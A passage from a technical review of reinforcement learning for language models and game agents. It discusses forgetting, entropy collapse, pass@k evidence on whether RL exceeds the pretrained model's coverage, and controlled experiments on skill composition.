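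Even with a good critic, an agent can lose skills it doesn't get to use. At the start of RL, it mostly meets situations near the beginning of the task. The same weights control its behaviour later in the task, so learning to handle the beginning can make that later behaviour worse, and nothing corrects this until the agent gets that far. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting in several tasks.

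In NetHack, a game of exploring a dungeon with many levels, the starting policy had learned by imitating a rule-based program. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary RL made it worse, and it didn't recover. With a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, it scored more than 10,000. To check that the agent was forgetting what it had learned by imitation, the researchers also started games on deeper levels during RL and recorded how well it still played there. The teacher was a program, but the same forgetting should happen after imitating people. Baker and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their Minecraft agent, which stalled early without a KL penalty.

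In another task, a robot had to complete four steps in order, and the starting policy could do only the last two. Ordinary RL worked no better from this policy than from random weights. The robot succeeded 80% of the time when it was also trained to imitate the starting policy in stored situations from the last two steps.

The NetHack penalty failed completely on the robot task. It applied to every situation the agent visited, including the first two steps, where imitating the starting policy did not help. This kind of penalty suits a program like AlphaStar, whose human data covered entire games. If the human data covers only part of a task, the program needs to stay close to it in that part and be free to change elsewhere.

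Language models may lose skills in a related way. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RL mostly reinforces a model's ability to solve problems it could already solve before training, which interferes with its ability to solve others and leaves it able to solve a smaller range of problems.

### Policies that stop trying alternatives

A policy can keep its skills but stop improving because it always does the same thing. Its entropy, −Σ p(a) × ln p(a), is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all actions are equally likely.

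Suppose a model knows two ways to solve a type of problem, one that works 60% of the time and another that works 90% of the time. If it uses each half the time, RL quickly shifts it to the better method. If it uses the better method only once in 1,000 attempts, the average adjustment to that method's score is 250 times smaller. With eight attempts at each problem, it would try the better method on fewer than 1% of problems.

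Imitation can cause this kind of certainty. A network that trains repeatedly on the same examples can memorise them and become almost certain of every next step. But imitation does not always have this effect, because a network that imitated many people perfectly would make choices as varied as theirs.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a language model with four billion weights to imitate mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes, then applied the same RL to both versions. The average entropy per token was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. If every choice were between two tokens, these values would mean the less likely one had a probability of about 4.5% after 2 passes and 0.4% after 32. The table gives average scores on eight tests.

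| Training before RL | Score before RL | Score after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly undone | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The version with the highest score before RL had the lowest score after it. To partly undo the imitation, Liu and colleagues averaged each weight with its value before imitation, then restored the original values for the units that contributed most to overconfident predictions. This nearly halved the model's score, but RL more than made up the loss. Averaging alone gave a final score of 17.0, so it accounts for most of the benefit.

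This is good evidence that too much imitation can limit what RL achieves later. Low entropy may not be the only reason. During RL, the version with 32 passes had larger gradients than the one with 2, but its weights moved less, which Liu and colleagues interpret as lost plasticity. Thirty-two passes is an extreme amount of imitation. In a similar experiment with a larger model that learned to use tools, long imitation lowered the final score only from 53.8 to 52.5.

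Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found the same pattern with less repetition. Eight passes over a dataset gave better scores before RL than two passes, but visibly worse scores after it. In tests with Llama-3-8B, the score before RL explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. The model's loss on examples it had not trained on and its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts were better predictors. However, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

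Kang and colleagues say the solutions in this kind of training come from leading AI models, so their results are better evidence of the dangers of prolonged imitation than of any flaw in human examples. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that after too much imitation, RL can only partly restore a model's lost ability on tasks unlike its training data.

The method of imitation matters as well as its duration. *PriFT* (2026) tested a method that gives more weight to tokens that already have high probability under the model. Before RL, the resulting model was better than one trained by ordinary imitation, but it improved less during RL, especially in its chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the method concentrating probability on fewer lines of reasoning.

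RL can also cause the collapse by itself, because it keeps reinforcing choices that are already nearly certain. *UloRL* (2025) tested this in three language models by not training on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicted with high probability. Entropy then rose, whereas it fell during ordinary training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also traces the collapse mainly to the tokens that RL reinforces, and it controls entropy by adjusting their weight in training.

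Simpler remedies seem less reliable. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed entropy bonus is not enough either.

*Revisiting Entropy* found that a model can improve without losing entropy. However, more entropy does not reliably mean better performance. As in StarCraft, the useful variety is among approaches that sometimes work.

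## What a pretrained language model puts within reach of reinforcement learning

A language model with random weights produces random strings of tokens, so RL would almost never find a correct proof or program to reward. After pretraining on human text, the model solves some problems some of the time, so RL has correct answers to reward. How often the model solves a problem before RL begins largely determines whether RL can make it better at that problem.

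### Learning from answers that a program can check

In RL with checkable rewards, a program grades the model's work by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, repeats three steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16, picking each token at random according to its probabilities.
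2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training raises the probability of the better answers and lowers that of the worse ones.

The weight of each answer in the third step is

(r − r̄) / s

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is right, it gets a weight of about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, however useful a solution would have been.

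A problem that is out of reach when RL starts can come within reach later. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability 0.0001. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a right answer is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.0016, which is about one group in 625. If practice on other problems raises the model's probability of solving this one to 0.01, about one group in seven contains a right answer.

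The usual measure of what a model can solve with repeated tries is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is right:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.0001, pass@1 is 0.01% and pass@1,024 is 9.7%. Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, and the averages for small and large k can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1,024 |
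|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.0001% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model much more accurate but nearly eliminated its ability to solve problem B. Entropy collapse, in which a policy stops trying alternatives, could cause this.

### What the theory proves about coverage

*Coverage* is how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coverage coefficient

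C = the largest value of p\*(y|x) / q(y|x)

over all prompts x and answers y. Here q is the starting model and p\* is the best policy under a KL penalty for moving away from it. A large C means poor coverage. If the best policy almost always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gives it with probability 0.0001, C is about 10,000. That is also roughly how many samples the starting model needs to produce the answer once.

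The KL penalty limits C. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of β, the best policy can't make any answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start, or about 22,000 times for β = 0.1.

Their main theorem concerns the number of samples that an algorithm has to draw. Unless it has a large share of all possible answers graded, this number is at least a constant times

min{ C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) }

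where d is the number of adjustable parameters. The proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among many. An algorithm can sample from the starting model until the answer turns up, which takes about C tries, or it can search through possible settings of the parameters, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with d.

This is a limit on computation. Foster and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm, which deliberately tries unusual answers, needs few graded answers even when coverage is poor. But nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm draws many samples from the starting model and sends only the informative ones to the grader, so it needs little grading, but the number of samples it draws depends on C.

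The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Training adjusts only a simple final layer on top of fixed features, and the algorithm can learn about the model only by sampling from it. The proof also uses a single prompt, so there are no easier problems to practise on first. The theorem shows that poor coverage can make RL infeasible, but not that it always does.

Under further assumptions, exploring one step at a time removes much of the difficulty. Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. The coefficient is then about a million for the whole answer but only 2 for each step. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm able to restart from partial answers can depend on the per-step coefficient instead. Saved states gave Go-Explore a similar advantage in Montezuma's Revenge.

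In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how a model acquires good coverage by learning to predict text. They consider answers drawn from the distribution behind the training data, and measure the share that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than that distribution is. They prove that a small share is both necessary and sufficient for the best of about N samples to be reliably good. Training a model to predict the next token tends to make this share small, even for long texts on which the model's total prediction error is large.

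A simplified case shows how KL divergence and coverage can differ. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses a certain technique, and a very simple model learns only how often the technique appears in a sample of 500 texts. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 uses it. In that case the model gives the technique a probability of zero, and the KL divergence from the data is infinite. Yet the model's coverage looks excellent, because it misses only 0.1% of what people write. That 0.1% could be the part that matters for the claim that human data imposes a ceiling.

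Chen and colleagues also assume that the data already contain good answers with some minimum probability, and that the model can represent the data's distribution. Their result therefore explains how a model inherits the range of human solutions, but gives no guarantee for a solution that nobody has written down.

### Starting models that catch up

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used six sets of maths problems to compare RL-trained models with their starting models. Most of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and one was a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL-trained models were better when each model had one try, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries, and up to 1,024 on some sets. On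 the Minerva problems, the largest starting model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version with 128 tries. Tests on code and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
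| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's first-try accuracy but lowered its pass@256 by about five points. The table also shows that the model was still far below the supposed ceiling. After 450 steps, it solved 28.3% of the problems on its first try, while the starting model could solve 69.1% within 256 tries.

Their stronger conclusion is that all the reasoning paths of the RL-trained models already exist in the starting models. The evidence for this is mixed. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, one starting model solved 23, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved. But in a list of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the starting model did not. The researchers also found that the starting model was quite likely to write the RL-trained model's answers, but they checked this for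 only two problems.

A KL penalty did not preserve coverage here, although one had helped AlphaStar keep its range of strategies. Compared with training without a penalty, a penalty weight of 0.001 gave about the same pass@1 but a much lower pass@128. The researchers report only this weight.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) gives another example of RL improving what a model could already do. The researchers looked at 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got them wrong before RL when it always chose the most probable token, and right afterwards. The researchers then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before RL.

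| k | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The starting model solved all 29 problems. But it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random try, so they were never close to the limit of its abilities. The result shows where this RL run found its improvements, but it is little evidence of whether RL could solve much harder problems.

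In another experiment, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain came from formatting. A short RL run on a similar small model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while the share that were correct regardless of format changed much less. After 2,000 more training steps, the share that were correct regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so short runs may understate what RL can teach.

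Learning from better examples seems to widen coverage more easily. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the model it started from at every k they tested. If a limit exists, it comes partly from the examples the model has seen so far.

### Problems that only the trained model solves

ProRL is the main attempt to show that longer RL can achieve more. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. It trained this model for an unusually long time with a KL penalty and replaced the penalty's reference policy from time to time, somewhat as DeepNash did. ProRL concluded that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve.

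Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this with far more samples in *The Invisible Leash?*. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each maths problem, up to 16,384 for a collection of puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 for other tasks. The table covers the second version of ProRL.

| Who solved the question at least once | Maths | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
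| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 | 2,388 |
| Only ProRL | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 | 175 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 | 793 |

ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 tries on average, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it within 8,192 tries, and the same chance that only the second does. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses were more than three times as common.

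The gains varied by task. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of samples tested. This is the best evidence in the study that RL extended the model's range, and it fits the idea that RL can add more where pretraining provided less practice. But on a task that involves counting the legs in a group of animals, ProRL scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one sample, and 30% to its 40% with 1,024.

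Training with more samples per problem may help. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL, with 16 samples per problem, stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Further training raised its average maths score only from 61.69 to 62.02. On code, continuing with 512 samples per problem added 1.48 points, while continuing with 16 added 0.74. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a group of 512 samples contains a right answer about one time in 20, compared with one in 625 for a group of 16. But the larger group has 32 times as many samples, so finding a right answer still takes the same number of samples on average. The larger groups must help in some other way, perhaps by making each update less noisy.

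Cai and colleagues make the strongest claim against a ceiling in their June 2026 study. They trained five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights, in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. They trained the model to imitate those solutions, then applied RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

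On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 (a set of 500 competition problems), the starting models together left 538 problems unsolved after 256 tries. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, for a net gain of 188. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

These totals are uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 53 problems unsolved before training according to the study's benchmark scores, but 86 according to its problem count. The two sources agree on 170 for the Llama model, which had the largest gain. Some of the starting scores also seem too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on its first try, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for plain Qwen2.5-7B. If a length limit or the answer format lowered the DeepSeek model's score, some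 of its newly solved problems required no new mathematics.

The study also can't show that RL alone passed the starting model's limit, because the teacher's solutions came first. It didn't include a model that learned from the teacher without RL. But it does suggest that a little outside help can be enough to pass that limit. Each model saw only 60 to 103 teacher solutions, far fewer than in ordinary imitation training, and these may have let RL learn from some problems that were otherwise hopeless.

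### Lucky guesses and missing successes

When k is large, a model has many chances to reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries and a 99.97% chance within 8,192. Models don't guess every number equally often, but a model whose answers vary more will hit more right numbers by luck, which favours the starting model because its answers vary more. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues found that the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 tries and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Lucky guesses could account for this difference of three problems.

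Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning on problems they rarely solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the starting model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four of six. They found the same pattern in code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Luck therefore doesn't explain the overall result, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

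Failure to find a solution is just as hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The starting models could probably solve some of the 226 problems at similarly low rates. Even 16,384 failures are compatible with a success rate of one in 6,000.

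### What a budget can buy

No finite number of samples can prove that a model's success rate is zero, and in principle it never is. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called *softmax*, which gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer of allowed length is possible, including solutions that no person has thought of. However, Yue and colleagues sampled with a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, about 5% of the total probability, so their tests excluded some answers that the model could have given in training.

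A pretrained model may be able to produce a solution that RL is still very unlikely to find. If a solution needs 1,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, that exact text has a probability of about 10^−46. Many other texts may express the same idea, but an idea that depends on several unlikely steps can still be too improbable to find with any realistic amount of sampling. Human text thus limits RL mainly by determining how much sampling each discovery takes. Yue and colleagues describe the pretrained prior as a double-edged sword. It makes RL on language possible, because random text would almost never earn a reward. But most answers that stray far from the prior are nonsense, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does.

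RL can also make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On one graph-colouring puzzle, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on the first try, compared with 12% for the starting model. Both solved every question within 2,048 tries, so their pass@2048 scores were equal. But if a larger task required solving 20 such puzzles in a row, with no chance to check each one, the starting model would complete it about four times in 10^19 attempts and ProRL 44% of the time. Greater reliability on short problems can therefore amount to a new ability on long ones, which studies that test only short problems will miss.

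The amount of training RL needs also depends on how the training is designed. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) argues that RL for language models is inefficient because the model has to work from everything it has written so far, whereas AlphaZero sees the current board. Yuan and Xie tested this on a simple lock that opens after ten correct choices and resets after a mistake. A small network that saw the lock's current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while one that saw only its own past choices had not opened the lock after 800,000. Neither network had any human data, so human data can't explain the second one's failure.

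They then trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles in both ways, with the same RL algorithm.

| Puzzle | Sees all its past moves | Sees the current position |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

A separately trained model did part of the task by working out the new position after each move. Even so, the pretrained model was the same in both columns. If Yuan and Xie had tried only the usual method, the results for Sokoban and Futoshiki would have looked like a limit set by pretraining.

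## Experiments that control what the model saw in pretraining

Sampling can show that a language model rarely solves a problem before RL, but not whether its pretraining data contained examples of the necessary skill. If a model starts checking its own answers after RL, that data may have included thousands of worked solutions in which people do this, or none, and nobody can search all of it to find out. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Echo Chamber* that the makers of Qwen, the family of models used in much of this research, have not disclosed the synthetic maths and code in its training data.

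Some researchers therefore build the training data themselves, so that they know which skills it contains. They can then test separately whether RL adds *component skills*, which are single operations such as adding two numbers, and whether it adds *new combinations*, which are combinations of known component skills that were absent from the earlier training.

### A worked example

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a 12-layer transformer on a made-up system of 20 letters. Rules let a letter expand into a string, or the string contract back into the letter. Three of the rules were:

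a ↔ qs, q ↔ nd, s ↔ iq

The pretraining data consisted of chains of 5 to 50 steps, each applying one randomly chosen rule. The component skills are therefore single uses of a rule. In RL, the model had to reduce a string to the letter it came from. For the string ndiq and the letter a, the component skills give a three-step solution:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

There are two kinds of valid shortcut, and the pretraining data contained neither.

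- A *macro contraction* merges successive steps. For example, qiq → a merges iq → s with qs → a.
- A *parallel contraction* carries out independent steps at once. For example, ndiq → qs replaces nd and iq together.

Either shortcut reduces the solution to two steps. The researchers knew every rule, so they could also recognise invalid shortcuts, such as nd → a.

The model needed shortcuts because its answers could not exceed 256 tokens. The ordinary solution fit within this limit at level 1, and each further level required one more step. RL used GRPO on levels 1 to 3 only, with four answers per problem. It rewarded any answer that had the right format and ended in the right letter, even if the steps in between were invalid.

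Within 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 test problems at level 1, 3 at level 2, 1 at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL, it could reliably solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The pretrained model failed partly because of the token limit. It might have solved some of these problems with longer answers, whereas RL taught it shortcuts.

At first, RL mainly made the model better at single steps. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The model kept finding new macros, but by the end it mostly reused ones that had appeared at earlier checkpoints.

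The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. This worked faster at first but then levelled off, and many of the resulting shortcuts were invalid. GRPO avoids this by also learning from wrong answers. Ignoring some details of the algorithm, it makes a shortcut more common if

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. Here n of the G answers to a problem are correct, and k⁺ and k⁻ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that contain the shortcut. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one correct answer and both incorrect ones. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning would copy it along with the rest of the correct answer.

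The shortcuts also depended on how the pretraining data arranged the single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two datasets with about the same share of contractions, but contractions followed each other more often in one of them. RL produced far more shortcuts after pretraining on that dataset. The model therefore needed practice at applying several contractions in a row, as well as knowledge of the rules. This makes the new combinations a smaller departure from the pretraining data, because RL was compressing a kind of procedure that the model had already seen.

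The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. They gave the logical operations unfamiliar names and taught the model only single simplifications before RL. At the four levels where simplifying one step at a time would exceed the token limit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts after RL. Before RL, it had rarely solved any, even within 1,024 attempts.

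RL training required Qwen3-4B to learn a shortcut that simplifies "X xor (Y xor Y)" to X. The model also learned a similar shortcut that training had not required, and correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits. But it simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X, which takes a different kind of shortcut, in none of 11 circuits. The researchers did not control the model's pretraining data, and the unfamiliar names only partly solve that problem.

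### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether RL could extend a model's reasoning to longer problems. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems about subjects such as zoo animals. Pretraining included only problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

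They then applied GRPO to copies of the model, training each on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved accuracy on the first try but never pass@128, whichever range it used. On longer problems, RL with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. Pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had trained on.

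Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends what a model can do only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The first condition partly reflects a ceiling on the score, because the model could already solve nearly all the short problems within 128 attempts.

The second condition is needed because GRPO can learn only from groups of attempts that include both right and wrong answers. With six attempts per problem, the share of such groups depends on the model's success rate as follows.

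| Success rate on one attempt | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 99% | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues use these conditions to explain why the starting models that Yue and colleagues tested caught up with the RL-trained ones. They argue that pretraining already covers standard maths and code well. That can't be the whole explanation, because RL lowered the pass@256 of one starting model that still had plenty of room to improve after 256 attempts.

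Easy problems can also be more useful than the edge-of-competence condition suggests. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) used a similar task and a model pretrained on easier problems. After RL on only difficulty-20 problems, the model solved 43% of test problems at that difficulty. Training on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 20 raised this to 85%, and a mixture that stopped at 17 still gave 79%. Training only on very easy problems also failed. The researchers also proved, for a greatly simplified transformer, that without easy examples RL barely changes the model, even if training time grows exponentially with problem length.

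In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting but only two operations in a second, and varied the second setting's share of the pretraining data. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed there. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model could therefore build on two-operation examples to solve much longer problems, but it needed a fair number of those examples. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens.

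### Choosing among known patterns

Zhao and colleagues instead studied how pretraining influences the kind of answer a model settles on during RL. They trained models with 150 million and one billion weights on public mathematical texts and up to three collections of AI-written solutions. Two collections used computer code, and the third used ordinary language. The researchers did not withhold a skill, but each collection had a recognisable format, so they could track which one the model was following as RL trained it on GSM8K.

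RL usually made the model answer almost entirely in one format, often within the first pass through the problems. In the smaller model, this improved accuracy but slightly lowered pass@64. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some answers in another format and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same first-try accuracy.

RL did not always converge on the best format. In one comparison, the smaller model initially wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in the other, and RL moved it to the second. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, RL converged on that format, although the second was more accurate at the start, and the final model was worse. A pretraining mixture can therefore limit RL even when it contains a better alternative.

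The improvement went beyond format. RL on GSM8K also raised a larger model's score on the harder MATH500 from 33.4% to 43.8%. This is weak evidence about new combinations, because the AI-written collections were based largely on the training problems from these two benchmarks.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar results in chess with data from human play. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on Lichess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles.

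On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also reinforced more wrong moves. A probability just below 5% is much higher than the 1 in 10,000 that Google gave for AlphaGo's move 37, so this is only modest evidence that RL can find moves people overlook. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed.

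Models that predicted human games better before RL were also better at puzzles after it. With the most RL, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.99. Model size may explain part of this, but nothing in these results suggests that learning more from human games held RL back.

### Do component skills predict the result?

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether knowing the component skills is enough for RL to teach a combination. The task has two operations on a five-digit string. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carried 1. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives

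48213 → 82134 → 12134

Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu used three ready-made models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, so the experiment controlled their fine-tuning but not their pretraining. Some learned only F, and others learned both operations. Some then saw 100 or 300 examples of combinations. All went through the same GRPO training, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives single-attempt accuracy before and after RL.

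| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

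In the fourth row, all three models could carry out F and G almost perfectly, but only Gemma improved with RL. Before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems by chance at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough to get learning started.

Occasional success on whole problems before RL was the better predictor of improvement. Nine of the 18 versions in the table never solved a test problem in 64 attempts before RL, and eight of those stayed at zero. The other nine all improved, so this predictor is right for 17 of the 18. Predicting improvement only for versions that had mastered both operations is right for 13. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills adds anything to measuring success on whole problems.

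Component skills still mattered. A hundred examples of combinations were enough for models that already knew both operations, but did not help models that knew only F. The measure of component skills was also imperfect, because after 300 combinations, models that had learned only F beforehand could sometimes use G within a solution but almost always failed when asked to perform G alone.

### Where the studies agree and differ

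In these experiments, RL did not make up for missing component skills, but it could sometimes combine skills in ways that the earlier training did not contain. The main disagreement is over how much experience of combining skills a model needs before RL.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to do arithmetic with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers, then applied RL to problems with three to five linked parts. RL helped substantially if the earlier examples had included two-part problems. Without them, RL didn't help at all, even though the model had learned to solve the individual parts.

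*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a better result from component skills alone. A Llama model with one billion weights learned the component skills and then practised combining them through RL, which raised its score on unfamiliar combinations from 21% to 37%. A version that imitated examples of combinations before RL reached only 17%, though it did better on familiar combinations. This result is compatible with Qu's if RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. The Llama model solved about a fifth of the unfamiliar problems before RL, whereas two of Qu's models solved none.

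Results also depend on whether the RL training includes problems that combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate maths skills and found that they usually failed when a problem required two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills was not enough for tasks such as a series of insertions and deletions in a list. A model trained on whole problems can go beyond the exact forms it has seen. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, it could solve problems whose expressions had a structure absent from training, although some lopsided structures remained difficult.

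### The limits of small synthetic tasks

The new combinations in these studies are simple. In Qu's task, only 22 sequences of two to four operations include both F and G, so 300 examples probably covered nearly all of them. The test problems had new digits but may not have required any new sequence. The letter system allows many more combinations, but its rules determine in advance which shortcuts are valid.

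Each task also has an exact checker and a short list of component skills that the researchers chose. A real mathematical problem can have several solutions that use different skills, and when it is unclear which skills a solution needs, researchers can't check whether a model has them. The tasks also don't test whether a model can invent a new component, such as a concept that makes an old problem easier.

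The small models have learned almost nothing outside their task, while a large language model has been trained on a vast number of skills and many ways of combining them. The large model may therefore occasionally succeed on problems where a small one would get no reward. The experiments show how earlier training affects RL, but most of their controlled training data came from computer programs or other AI models. Only the chess study mainly used records of what people did.

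## Reinforcement learning with and without human reasoning examples

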